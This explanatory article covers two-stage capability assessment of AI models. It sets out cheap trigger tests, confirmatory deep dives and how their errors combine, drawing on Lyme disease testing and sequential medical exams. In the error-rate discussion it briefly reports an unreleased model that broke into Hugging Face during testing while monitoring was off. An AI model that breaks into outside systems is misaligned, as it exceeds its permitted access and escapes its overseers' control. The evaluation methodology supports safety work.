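# Two-stage capability assessment of AI models: sensitive first-stage triggers and confirmatory tests

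## What a two-stage assessment is

A two-stage assessment is a method for testing many cases when few of them are serious and examining every one thoroughly would cost too much. Every case takes a cheap first test. Those with a clean result stop there, and the rest get a longer examination that decides the outcome. In breast-cancer screening, for example, a woman whose mammogram looks suspicious returns for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, because a mammogram does not diagnose cancer. Some medical schools test their students the same way, with one exam for everybody and a second for those whose first result was in doubt.

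AI developers have a similar problem. Before releasing a model, they want to know whether it could give real help with, say, a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and finding out properly takes specialists and time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, uses both automated "Scalable Evaluations" for every covered model and "Deep Dives", in which experts gather further evidence. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was rewriting these rules because they no longer fitted the systems it was building.

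### One model from start to finish

Suppose a developer is worried about its model's biology capabilities. It starts from a **capability threshold**, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what a model can do in the world, not its score on a test. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No automated test measures that directly, so the developer writes 40 laboratory problems as a proxy and uses software to mark the answers.

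These 40 problems are the **first stage**, or trigger. The developer sets a **referral cut** of 16. A model that solves 16 or more goes on to a fuller examination, and the developer clears a model that solves fewer. The developer expects a dangerous model to solve well over 16, but deliberately sets the cut low in case it does not.

With a plain prompt the model solves 13 problems, which would clear it. The developer then repeats the test with a search tool, several attempts at each problem and a variant of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions, and it solves 26. The difference comes from **elicitation**, the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training for a purpose) and effort used to bring out the most a model can do in a test. OpenAI aims for roughly what a determined attacker could get out of the model, but still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because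 someone may later find a better technique. Errors from weak elicitation therefore almost always make a dangerous model look safe.

The model's score of 26 is well over the cut, so the developer sends it to the second stage, the **confirmatory assessment**. Specialists spend six weeks on this assessment, which has 30 harder problems and a pass line of 15. The model solves 12, so they judge it to be below the threshold, and the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards.

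### Why one test seldom serves

Suppose that developers put 200 models through the same first stage, and that 10 of the 200 really are above the threshold. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, but not outlandish):

| | Referred | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Below the threshold | 38 | 152 | 190 |
| Total | 47 | 153 | 200 |

The **base rate** is the share of all tested models that are truly above the threshold, 10 in 200, or 5%. **Sensitivity** is the share of models above the threshold that the test flags, 9 of 10, or 90%. **Specificity** is the share of models below it that the test clears, 152 of 190, or 80%. The one dangerous model among the 153 cleared is a **miss**. A **false alarm** is a model below the threshold that someone treats as above it. If the developers stopped after this test and put strong safeguards on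 every model it flagged, they would have 38 false alarms, about four for every dangerous model caught. With a second stage, those 38 models are instead referred for a fuller examination, and each becomes a false alarm only if that examination also wrongly places it above the threshold.

Raising the cut reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. If the cut were 24 problems instead of 16, the test might flag only 10 harmless models but miss 4 of the 10 dangerous ones. Any single test has this trade-off as long as the scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap.

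The other remedy is to skip the quick test and examine every model in full. At six weeks a model, one team would need 1,200 weeks, or about 23 years, to examine all 200, compared with a little over five years for the 47 referred models. Real confirmatory work is also slow. OpenAI's list of possible Deep Dives includes attack exercises by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by independent evaluators. Releases, however, have sped up. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the framework, OpenAI said that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing has to keep pace.

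What makes the combination work is that the second stage can repair only one of the first stage's two errors. A harmless model that the trigger flags gets another hearing. A dangerous model that the trigger clears does not, and a flawless confirmatory assessment would still leave the one miss in the table exactly where it was. Hence the usual advice to make the first test sensitive and let the second supply the specificity. (A real second stage errs too, and the error rates of the stages then multiply in ways that depend on whether both tests fail on the same models.)

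The table also takes as given which ten models are dangerous, which nobody knows in practice. Developers learn of an underestimate when something goes wrong, if at all. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on an unreleased model when, during testing, it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the lack of monitoring by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is not a documented miss by a first-stage test, but it is the same kind of mistake, and it also left a capable model without a safeguard it needed.

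### Two meanings of "false positive"

The meaning of "false positive" varies across the fields that use two-stage testing. In medicine, a positive result means that the test found the disease, so a false positive is a healthy person whom the test flags. In examining, a positive result is a pass, so a false positive is a student who passes but should not have. Homer, Fuller and Pell (2018) use the term this way in *The benefits of sequential testing*, a study of a two-part examination at the medical school in Leeds. They counted two false positives in the fourth year in 2016. Both students would probably have passed on the first part alone but failed once the examiners had the results of the second. If incompetence were treated as the disease, the same two students would be false negatives.

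| | In medicine | In examining |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | A sick person whom the test clears: "false negative" | An incompetent candidate who passes: "false positive" |
| False alarm | A healthy person whom the test flags: "false positive" | A competent candidate who fails: "false negative" |

The difference matters in practice because an instruction to reduce false positives has opposite effects in the two settings. An examiner raises the pass mark on the first part and calls more people back, while a doctor makes the screening test harder to trigger and calls fewer people back. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" mean the same thing in both settings.

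Exams and AI assessments also differ in which scores cause concern. An examiner gives the second part to candidates who do badly in the first, while an AI developer gives the second test to models that do well. A high pass mark in the first part of an exam is therefore the same precaution as a low referral cut for an AI model, since both send more cases to the second stage.

### Three ways to use the second result

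After a model has been through both stages, the developer needs a rule for combining the two results into one verdict. Three such rules are in common use, and they can give different verdicts on the same model.

The second result may replace the first. Most people think of confirmatory tests this way. After a clean biopsy, for example, they no longer count the suspicious mammogram as evidence of cancer. The imaginary model solved 12 of 30 problems in its second stage, under the pass line of 15, so under this rule it is below the threshold regardless of its first result. Personnel psychologists have a similar rule, the multiple-hurdle system, in which an applicant must pass a separate cutoff at each stage and a high first score cannot make up for a low second one.

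Pooling treats both stages as one long test. The model solved 26 of 40 and then 12 of 30, which makes 38 of 70, or 54%. If the pass line for the whole test is half, the model is now above it, on the same evidence. Leeds pools results in this way. Homer and colleagues stress that the second part is not a resit. It follows within 15 working days, the school does not try to teach the weaker students anything in between, and the pass or fail decision rests on performance over both parts. The purpose is to collect more information about people near the line, so it would be odd to discard the results from the first part.

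*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation*, a guide to modelling the choice in hiring, draws on work by Ock and Oswald to explain the trade-off between pooling scores and using separate hurdles. Pooling often preserves more information and picks better performers, while separate hurdles save money because only candidates who pass the earlier stages take the expensive tests. The Leeds design has some of both advantages, since it adds up the scores but gives the second part only to those who need it. As a precondition, Homer and colleagues insist that examiners plan the content of both parts together, as one examination. Forty automatically marked questions and a laboratory study with human volunteers have no common scale, so a developer who added up their scores would have to invent the weights.

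That is one reason why AI developers may prefer the remaining option, a committee that weighs all the evidence. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group receives the automated results. It can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a Deep Dive first. It bases its judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations. A committee can consider facts that a formula leaves out. For example, ten of the 40 first-stage problems may have leaked into the model's training data, in which case 26 overstates its ability, or the specialists may have run short of time, in which case 12 understates it. OpenAI also uses Deep Dives to check that its automated tests measure the right things, so an expert examination may change the committee's view of the test as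 well as the model.

The assessment's error rate is harder to predict when a committee decides the verdict. If the second result replaces the first, anyone who knows the error rates of both tests can work out the error rate of the whole assessment. Pooling the results makes the calculation harder but still possible. With a committee, nobody can do it in advance, because the members have no written rule for turning evidence into a verdict, and people with a launch date in mind may weigh an ambiguous result differently.

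### Where the design comes from

The terms sensitivity and specificity come from medicine, as do the most familiar examples, but much of the mathematics came from factory inspection. In 1929 Dodge and Romig devised a method they called double sampling to tell good batches of goods from bad ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the inspector took a second sample only if the first was equivocal, and both the size of the second sample and the standard for accepting the batch could depend on the first result.

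Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) extends staged testing to a procedure with no fixed number of stages. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. Weitzman's *Sequential Testing for Selection* shows how the stopping rule works for applicants to a school or a job. After each answer, the computer calculates a ratio: the probability of the answers so far if the applicant will succeed, divided by their probability if the applicant will fail. The user sets two error rates beforehand, α for accepting an applicant who will fail and β for rejecting one who would have succeeded. The test accepts the applicant when the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α and rejects the applicant when it falls below β/(1 − α). With α at 5% and β at 15%, the answers must favour success by more than 17 to 1 for acceptance, but need only favour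 failure by a little over 6 to 1 for rejection. Applicants near the dividing line, for whom extra questions are most useful, generally need more of them than the rest.

The idea also arose in employment testing. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, describes giving applicants the best test first, hiring or rejecting those with clear results, and testing the rest further. The manual finds little advantage in this method over a plain total score. It also advises employers to give the remaining tests to applicants they have already accepted, so that the records are complete when someone later checks the predictions, and this advice is still relevant to AI testing.

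Arbous and Sichel (1952), in *On the economies of a pre-screening technique for aptitude test batteries*, later calculated how many good applicants an employer loses by using a short test to decide who takes the full set. They found that the loss stays at or below 1.5% in all practical cases if the short test correlates with the full set at 0.8 or better. An employer can check that correlation by giving both tests to the same people. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser published a book in 1957 on tests as instruments for making decisions about people, which Green (1958) reviewed in *Lee J. Cronbach and Goldine C. Gleser. Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*. Barone, Boldt and Rock (1968), in *A Two Stage Decision Approach to the Selection Problem*, then worked out how to place two cutoffs on the first test, so that some applicants are accepted immediately, some are rejected immediately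 and the rest go on to the second stage.

A simple AI trigger has only one cutoff, because it either clears a model or refers it for further testing, and never concludes that a model is dangerous. A bigger difference is that the earlier designers had data on outcomes. Weitzman tried the sequential method on the records of 960 Navy enlisted men who had taken a 70-question selection test and then gone through electronics school. With testing capped at 70 questions, an average of between 5 and 19 was enough, depending on the error rates and the definition of failure. Weitzman could set the cutoffs and check the errors because the Navy had admitted all 960 men to the school and kept their final grades. AI developers have no comparable records of models whose real danger was later established.

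## How errors combine across the two stages

When the second result replaces the first, a two-stage assessment counts a model as dangerous only if both stages flag it. Statisticians call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because a clean result at either stage clears the model. Under the OR rule, one flag is enough to count the model as dangerous. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) sets out the mathematics of both rules for medical tests, which also applies to AI models.

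Staged testing saves money under the AND rule because a clean first result settles the verdict, so nobody has to run the second test. Under the OR rule, a flag settles the verdict instead, and the developer would have to run the long second test on the models that looked harmless, which are usually the majority.

### The two formulas

The two stages have sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂. We assume for now that the stages make their errors independently, meaning that among models truly above the threshold, a first-stage flag makes a second-stage flag neither more nor less likely. The same holds among models below the threshold.

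A dangerous model gets the right verdict only if both stages flag it. The first flags a share Se₁ of the dangerous models and the second flags a share Se₂ of those, so:

overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

A safe model becomes a false alarm only if both stages wrongly flag it. The first stage makes that mistake with probability 1 − Sp₁ and the second with probability 1 − Sp₂, so:

overall specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

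Two tests that are each 90% sensitive and 90% specific therefore make a pair that is 81% sensitive and 99% specific.

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article about testing for neglected tropical diseases, writes the second formula as Sp₁ + (1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂, which is equivalent and perhaps easier to read. The first test clears some of the healthy people, and the second clears a share of the rest. Swapping the tests doesn't change the result of either formula, so their order affects the cost but not the accuracy.

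### Why the second stage can only add misses

The two-stage assessment detects a dangerous model only if both stages flag it. Its overall sensitivity therefore cannot exceed that of the less sensitive stage, where the second stage's sensitivity is what it would be if that stage were applied to every model. This limit holds whether or not the errors of the two stages are independent.

A two-stage assessment raises a false alarm only when both stages flag a safe model, so its overall specificity is at least as high as that of the more specific stage. Adding a confirmatory assessment can therefore remove false alarms, but it can also clear dangerous models that the trigger caught, and it cannot catch any that the trigger missed.

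Overall sensitivity also has a minimum of Se₁ + Se₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), reached when the two stages miss entirely different models and their misses add up. Adding more stages under the same rule lowers sensitivity further. Three independent stages at 90% each would catch only 73% of dangerous models. Fanshawe and colleagues cite work by Hershey and others in which, for some combinations of accuracy, base rate and consequences, adding a test makes the whole sequence less useful.

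### One hundred models

In this invented example, developers assess 100 models, of which 5 are truly above the threshold. The first stage has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70. The second has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The two stages' errors are independent, and fractional numbers of models are averages over many such groups.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total | Share truly above |
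|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5 | 95 | 100 | 5% |
| Referred by the first stage | 4.90 | 28.50 | 33.40 | 14.7% |
| Flagged by both stages | 4.41 | 1.43 | 5.84 | 75.6% |

About a third of the models go on to the second stage, and only about one in seven of those is dangerous. Of the models that also test positive at the second stage, three in four are dangerous. The two stages together have a sensitivity of 88.2% and a specificity of 98.5%.

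The two stages together miss an expected 0.59 dangerous models. The trigger clears 0.10 of them, and the confirmatory assessment clears the other 0.49. A perfect trigger would only cut the expected misses to 0.50, while raising the sensitivity of the confirmatory assessment from 0.90 to 0.98 would cut them to 0.20. Lowering the referral threshold cannot prevent the second-stage misses, because the trigger has already referred those models.

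The 75.6% also depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 model in 100 were dangerous, the same two tests would produce an average of 0.88 true findings and 1.49 false ones per 100 models, so only 37% of the findings would be right.

### When both stages make the same mistake

Independence is a strong assumption. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical researchers often make it because it simplifies the calculations, and because manufacturers typically do not report how the errors of their tests are related. If the errors are related, each formula needs a correction. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the corrected versions:

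overall sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + c₊

overall specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + c₋]

c₊ is the covariance between the two tests' results among diseased animals, and c₋ is the same covariance among healthy animals. Each measures how far the tests agree beyond what chance would produce, and both are zero if the tests are independent. A positive c₊ raises the overall sensitivity towards its maximum, while a positive c₋ raises the number of false alarms.

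In the example of 100 models, the second stage would wrongly flag 5% of the 95 safe models, or 4.75, if it examined them all. If the two stages' errors are independent, the trigger refers only 1.43 of these. At worst it refers all 4.75, and then only about half of the confirmed findings are right. Dependence has much less effect on the number of dangerous models caught. The two stages together catch between 4.40 and 4.50 of the five, however their errors are related, because the trigger refers nearly every dangerous model. With a very sensitive trigger that is not very specific, dependence mainly affects the number of false alarms.

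Leaked test questions can produce the same error at both stages. Suppose a model has seen the trigger's biology questions and answers during training, and the specialists drew their harder problems from the same published sources. The model may then do well at both stages from memory, although it could not help anyone with a new problem. The second result looks like separate evidence but repeats the first error. Using the same faulty marking software at both stages would also cause this problem.

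Weak elicitation at both stages has the opposite effect, since it makes dangerous models look safe. If one team uses the same poor prompts and tools throughout, both stages will tend to miss the same models. This overlap raises the combined sensitivity in the formula, because a model missed at both stages counts as only one miss, but weak elicitation can also lower each stage's sensitivity enough to outweigh that gain. Suppose it lowers them from 0.98 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.70. Even with the greatest possible overlap, the assessment then catches at most 70% of dangerous models, and expected misses rise from 0.59 to at least 1.5.

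Errors can also coincide when neither test has a fault, because models just below the threshold are hard to distinguish from models just above it with any test. Suppose 19 of the 95 safe models are close to the threshold and 76 are far below it. The trigger flags 90% of the close ones and 15% of the others, for the same total of 28.5 as before. If the second stage tested all 95, it would flag 20% of the close ones and 1.25% of the others, which also gives the same total as before, 4.75. Errors are independent within each group, yet the number of safe models that both stages flag rises from 1.43 to 3.56. The close models are a fifth of the safe models but 60% of the safe models that the trigger refers, so the specialists wrongly flag 12.5% of the safe models they examine instead of 5%.

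Fanshawe and colleagues report figures for this effect from 1,309 adults in Oxford who had symptoms and took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The test detects traces of blood. Of the 1,299 people with no recorded cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those 129 (49%) tested positive again. Of the 1,170 who first tested negative, only 48 (4%) tested positive the second time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 people with no recorded cancer would have tested positive twice, rather than 63. Repeating one test is an extreme case, since a person who bleeds for a harmless reason may well still be bleeding at the second test. If an AI developer builds both stages from the same bank of questions, the errors are probably closer to this case than to independence.

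A developer can avoid assuming that errors are independent by measuring the second stage on models that the first stage has referred. The overall sensitivity equals Se₁ multiplied by the second stage's sensitivity among referred dangerous models, whether or not the errors are independent. Likewise, the overall false-alarm rate is the first stage's rate multiplied by the second stage's rate among referred safe models. The second stage's rates among referred models can differ a good deal from its rates among all models. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among the people the first has flagged and less sensitive among those it has cleared. When such data are unavailable, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation over the full range of possible dependence to see how much the answer changes.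 For the example above, that means reporting a range of 0 to 4.75 false alarms instead of the single figure 1.43.

### Blood tests for Lyme disease

Lyme disease is a good real-world check on this arithmetic, because American laboratories have tested for it in two stages for about thirty years and researchers have measured how each stage performs. The disease is a bacterial infection spread by tick bites. Most patients develop a spreading rash, and untreated infection can reach the nerves, heart and joints. The usual blood tests look for antibodies against the bacterium, which take some weeks to become reliably detectable.

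*Current Guidelines, Common Clinical Pitfalls, and Future Directions for Laboratory Diagnosis* (Moore, Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the method began. Experts met in 1994, concluded that no single test was good enough and settled on two tiers. The first is a sensitive enzyme test that measures the overall antibody response, but antibodies against other microbes can also set it off. If the result is positive or borderline, the laboratory runs an immunoblot, which shows antibodies against separate bacterial proteins as bands on a strip. For IgG, the antibody type that appears later in an infection, a positive result requires at least 5 of 10 particular bands. For the earlier type, IgM, it requires 2 of 3, and doctors should rely on it only in the first 30 days of illness. The criteria are strict because a single band is weak evidence of infection. In one study that Moore and colleagues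 cite, 43% of healthy people had one of the bands.

The modified version replaces the immunoblot with a second enzyme test, usually for different bacterial proteins. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) accepted it as an alternative in 2019, in a notice by Mead, Petersen and Hinckley (2019), *Updated CDC Recommendation for Serologic Diagnosis of Lyme Disease*. Moore and colleagues had already tabulated two comparisons of the versions, one by Branda's group and one by Wormser's:

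| | Standard (Branda) | Modified (Branda) | Standard (Wormser) | Modified (Wormser) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: rash, first sample | 42% | 53% | 38% | 58% |
| Sensitivity: rash, later sample | 57% | 89% | 27% | 67% |
| Sensitivity: illness beyond the skin | 87% | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Specificity: healthy people in affected areas | 99% | 99% | 99% | over 99% |

*The Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests for Lyme Disease in Humans*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found the same pattern for the standard version. Sensitivity was 46.3% in the first stage of the disease, 89.7% in the second and 99.4% in the third, while specificity was between 98.3% and 99.9%, depending on the comparison group. A single sensitivity figure for this method would mean little without knowing the mix of patients tested. Similarly, a confirmatory assessment for AI models might catch nearly every model far above the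 threshold but clear many that have only just crossed it.

The specificity formula fits Lyme disease testing fairly well. *Immunoblot Criteria for Diagnosis of Lyme Disease* pools several datasets and gives the immunoblot alone a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. One widely used first-tier test wrongly flagged 12% of healthy people in a recent study. Together, the two tests should wrongly flag about 0.5% if their errors are independent, and at most 3.9% if their errors overlap completely. The range in the meta-analysis is 0.1% to 1.7%. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different groups of people, but it suggests that the second tier removes most false alarms and that its errors are not fully independent of the first tier's. One known shared cause is other diseases whose antibodies cross-react in Lyme tests, and patients with these diseases accounted for most of the false alarms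 in the meta-analysis. Similarly, a leaked set of questions could raise a model's score at both stages.

### What the second tier costs in early disease

That recent study, *Evaluation of standard and modified two-tiered testing algorithms* (Horn, Menefee and colleagues, 2026), allows a much closer look at the misses. It used stored blood from 107 people with early Lyme disease and 144 healthy people from the same regions. Laboratories ordinarily stop after a negative first test, but the researchers ran both tiers regardless of the first result, using first-tier tests from two makers, Zeus and Gold Standard Diagnostics. They then worked out what each version of the algorithm would have concluded.

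| | Infected people found (of 107) | Healthy people cleared (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus first tier alone | 54 (50%) | 127 (88%) |
| Zeus, then immunoblot | 31 (29%) | 144 (100%) |
| Gold Standard first tier alone | 40 (37%) | 144 (100%) |
| Gold Standard, then immunoblot | 24 (22%) | 144 (100%) |
| Gold Standard, then second enzyme test | 38 (36%) | 144 (100%) |

After the Zeus test, the immunoblot removed all 17 false alarms but also wrongly cleared 23 of the 54 infected people whom the first tier had found. The first tier had already missed 53, so this version missed 76 infected people in total. After the Gold Standard test, which produced no false alarms, the immunoblot had no benefit in this sample and wrongly cleared 16 infected people. The second enzyme test wrongly cleared only 2.

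These results probably make the second tier look less useful than it is, because the controls were generally healthy and false alarms are more common among people with other illnesses. The researchers also left out 72 possible cases who had a small rash or none and a negative result on the first-tier Zeus test, which makes that test look more sensitive than it would in a clinic. Some of the rashes they included may not have been Lyme disease, which would make the test look less sensitive. Gold Standard Diagnostics employs at least one of the authors and ran its own tests on the samples, although its staff did not know which samples came from patients.

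The misses are not independent. Horn and colleagues report each test separately for the 69 patients who later gave a second sample. On these patients' first samples, Gold Standard's second-tier IgM test was positive for 20 and its IgG test for 13, so together they found at most 33. If the first tier did as well on these 69 people as on all 107, independent errors would leave at most about 12 positive on both tiers, but 22 were. Both tiers look for antibodies, so an infected person who has not yet made any will usually be negative on both. Time since infection therefore matters more than the choice of algorithm. Tao (2026), commenting on these results in *Serological testing for Lyme disease*, notes that the modified version was positive in 26% of patients in the first week after the rash appeared, 50% in the second week and 100% after that.

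Medicine can tolerate so many misses in early disease partly because doctors do not rely on the test at that stage. If a patient has been somewhere with infected ticks, doctors can diagnose the disease from a typical rash alone and treat it without waiting for laboratory results. The misses mainly harm patients with early symptoms and no clear rash. False alarms are also a serious problem, especially where the disease is rare. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, where only 10% of positive results were correct among patients with no recent travel to an affected region.

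The modified version may recover many of the lost cases, but its effect in ordinary practice is less certain than its results on stored samples. *Real-world Lyme disease testing results using modified vs standard two-tier test protocols* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 66,708 people tested each way by a large American laboratory. The odds of a positive result were 88% higher with the modified version in adults, and about the same in children. Nobody checked which of the extra positives had Lyme disease. More of the positives had IgM antibodies alone, which Tao describes as relatively poor in specificity, so some of the extra positives could be false. When Horn and colleagues paired the Zeus first tier with Zeus's own second-tier enzyme tests, the combination wrongly flagged 3 of the 144 healthy people, while the immunoblot had flagged none.

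## Evidence from sequential medical examinations

In Lyme testing the second result replaces the first, whereas Leeds medical school combines the marks from both parts of its examination. Leeds has published its students' results at each stage, which show how often the second stage changes the outcome and in which direction.

### Stations, marks and margins

An objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, is a practical test in which medical students move around a circuit of timed stations. At one station a student might question an actor who plays a patient with chest pain, and at the next examine a real patient or write a prescription. The examiner at each station fills in a standard mark sheet. According to MSCAA's *Station 2*, a training guide for examiners at British medical schools, the older practical exam was the "long case". A student spent about an hour with one patient,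 unobserved, and then answered any questions the examiners chose. The result depended a good deal on which patient and examiners the student got. Each patient and examiner has less effect on the result of an OSCE because it has many stations.

Luck still affects results, because nobody is equally good at everything and a short circuit of stations may happen to include or miss a student's few weak areas. Homer, Pell and Fuller studied final-year students station by station and found that which students were borderline changed considerably from one station to the next.

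Examiners measure the effect of chance on scores with the **standard error of measurement (SEM)**, the typical distance between a candidate's observed score and the score that unlimited testing would give. It equals the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − reliability), where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between candidates rather than chance.

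In a sequential OSCE, every student sits a short first part, and only those who beat the pass mark by a comfortable margin stop there. In MSCAA's example, the first part has ten stations and the margin is 2 SEM. If the pass mark is 60% and the SEM is 2 points, a student needs more than 64% to finish. A student with 61% has reached the pass mark but could easily have scored 58% on another ten stations. Everyone who scores 64% or less, including those below the pass mark, takes ten more stations, and the school judges them on all 20. The margin is then only 1 SEM, because a longer examination is more accurate.

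Schools differ in the details. The University of Aberdeen's *SOP for sequential OSCE year 5* (2021) sets 12 stations for everyone and exempts students from further testing if they beat the pass mark by three times another measure of error and pass at least eight stations. The others take nine more. Across all 21 stations, they need only reach the pass mark, with no margin, and pass 14 stations. Because the first cut is higher than the standard for passing, a student who falls short of it has not failed the exam.

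Leeds and Aberdeen both set the pass mark by borderline regression. Each examiner gives detailed marks and an overall grade, such as fail, borderline or pass. The school fits a line relating marks to grades, and the mark the line predicts for a borderline performance becomes the pass mark for that station.

### Why the second part is not a resit

Before 2011, Leeds gave its final-year students one long examination in May. Those who failed had some months of extra teaching and took a different examination in November, and the new result replaced the old one. Students who had narrowly passed in May by luck never took a second examination. A resit only for those who fail can therefore correct false alarms but not misses.

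Letting students retake the exam after extra teaching also creates new misses, because weak students get two chances to pass. If an incompetent student has a 30% chance of passing each attempt and learns nothing in between, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The teaching is meant to make the student competent before the second attempt. However, in *Advancing the OSCE*, Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2013) cite their earlier study of students with borderline or failing grades, most of whom did worse relative to their classmates in the fifth year than in the third, despite the extra help.

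A sequential examination recalls students who narrowly passed along with those who failed, so it may catch students whom the first part wrongly passed. A good performance in the second part also cannot erase a bad one in the first. The school does no teaching between the two parts, but students can revise on their own, and in the scheme's first year Leeds staff counselled recalled students on study skills and clinical practice. Some of the improvement in the second part may therefore be real learning.

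### What pooling does to the error rates

If a medical school let the second result replace the first, its examination could be no more sensitive than the weaker of the two parts. With 12 stations in each part, for example, the final decision would have all the error of a 12-station examination, because the school would discard what it had learned from the first 12.

Pooling the scores from both parts removes that limit. Suppose each part has 12 stations and an SEM of 4 points, errors are normally distributed, and a student's true ability is 3 points below the pass mark. If the school recalls anyone who scores less than 8 points above the pass mark, it recalls this student 99.7% of the time. If the second part alone then decides the result, the student fails about 77% of the time. Averaging over all 24 stations lowers the SEM to 4/√2, or about 2.8 points, and raises the student's chance of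 failing to about 86%.

Pooling the marks from both parts also helps competent students. A student whose true ability is 3 points above the pass mark would wrongly fail about 20% of the time if the second part alone decided the result, and about 14% of the time with pooled marks. Pooling reduces both wrong passes and wrong fails because the final decision uses twice as much evidence, whereas moving a cut score reduces one error only by increasing the other.

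Pooling still cannot catch an incompetent student whom the first part has cleared.

### What happened at Leeds

Leeds tried the sequential design with its final-year students in 2011. The old examination had 18 to 20 stations and took about three hours. To pass, a student had to score at least 1 standard error of measurement (SEM) above the pass mark and also pass 60% of the stations. The pilot cut the first part to 16 stations and raised the score needed to finish there to 2 SEM, or about 4 percentage points, above the pass mark. Students who scored lower took nine more stations.

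Pell and colleagues expected, based on earlier years' data, to recall between 8% and 16% of the class. They recalled 31 of the 228 students. The 1-SEM line was the old pass standard, so a recalled student above it would probably have passed the old examination, and one below it would probably have failed. The table also gives the 2016 results, which Homer and colleagues published later.

| | 2011, final year (16 + 9 stations) | 2016, fourth year (16 + 10) | 2016, final year (13 + 12) |
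|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared on the first part | 197 | 208 | 235 |
| Recalled, 1 to 2 SEM above the pass mark | 16 (15 passed, 1 failed) | 27 (25 passed, 2 failed) | 21 (21 passed, 0 failed) |
| Recalled, below that | 15 (9 passed, 6 failed) | 21 (9 passed, 12 failed) | 7 (6 passed, 1 failed) |
| All students | 228 | 256 | 263 |

In 2011 the second part changed the result for ten students. Nine who would probably have failed in May under the old system passed, so they could start work as doctors on time instead of waiting for the November examination and losing up to a year's salary. One student failed after a first part that would have been good enough to pass under the old system.

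Across the three examinations, 43 students fell below the old standard on the first part, and 24 of them eventually passed. Of the 64 recalled students who scored above it, 3 failed. The second part therefore changed the verdict for 27 of 747 students, eight in nine of them in the student's favour. Part of this imbalance comes from the old standard, which adds 1 SEM to the pass mark to keep out incompetent students. Pell and colleagues point out that this also increases the number of competent students who fail, so the second part had many false alarms to remove.

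There were too few changes in the other direction to estimate a rate. Two of them involved the two fourth-year students who failed in 2016 after a narrowly adequate first part, both because they had passed too few stations over the full sequence. Leeds fails such students whatever their total mark, because it doesn't want great skill at some stations to hide incompetence at others. Pooling marks alone would allow this, so the school also requires students to pass a minimum number of stations.

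In 2016, 11 verdicts changed in the fourth year and 6 in the final year. Homer and colleagues attribute the difference to the old pass standard, which was 1.4 standard deviations below the average mark in the fourth year and 2.0 below in the final year. When the standard is closer to the average, more students score close enough to it for luck to decide their result. A second stage is therefore more valuable in groups with many candidates near the pass standard.

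All these counts assume that the verdict on the full sequence is correct. The full sequence is a better measurement than the first part, but it still contains error. It also includes the marks from the first part, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. For this reason, Homer and colleagues describe the misclassified students as hypothetical. No one tested the 640 cleared students further, so any misses among them are unknown.

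### How much more reliable the longer test is

The first 16 stations in 2011 had a reliability of 0.709. For the full 25, Pell and colleagues report 0.792, a figure that they calculated and did not measure. Only 31 students sat the second part, all of them with low marks, and reliability means little in such a narrow group. They used the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test that is k times as long:

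new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.709 and k = 25/16 = 1.5625, the numerator is 1.108 and the denominator is 1.399, which gives 0.792.

Increasing the number of stations from 16 to 25 cuts the error in a student's average mark by a fifth, because the error falls with the square root of the number of stations and √(16/25) is 0.8. This reduction matters for students one or two standard errors of measurement from the pass mark, but hardly at all for those far above it.

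The formula assumes that the extra stations are as good as the existing ones and test the same general ability. Pell and colleagues predicted 0.739 for the 16 stations in the first part but got 0.709. They stress that a short first part needs high-quality stations because it has fewer of them to average out a bad one.

Leeds planned to shorten the first part by two stations a year until the examination had two parts of 12 stations each. If 18 stations have a typical reliability of 0.75, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.67 for 12 stations and 0.80 for 24. Most students would therefore get a less reliable examination than before, but this does little harm because their marks are far from the pass mark. Students near the pass mark would take all 24 stations, which would make their results more reliable than before.

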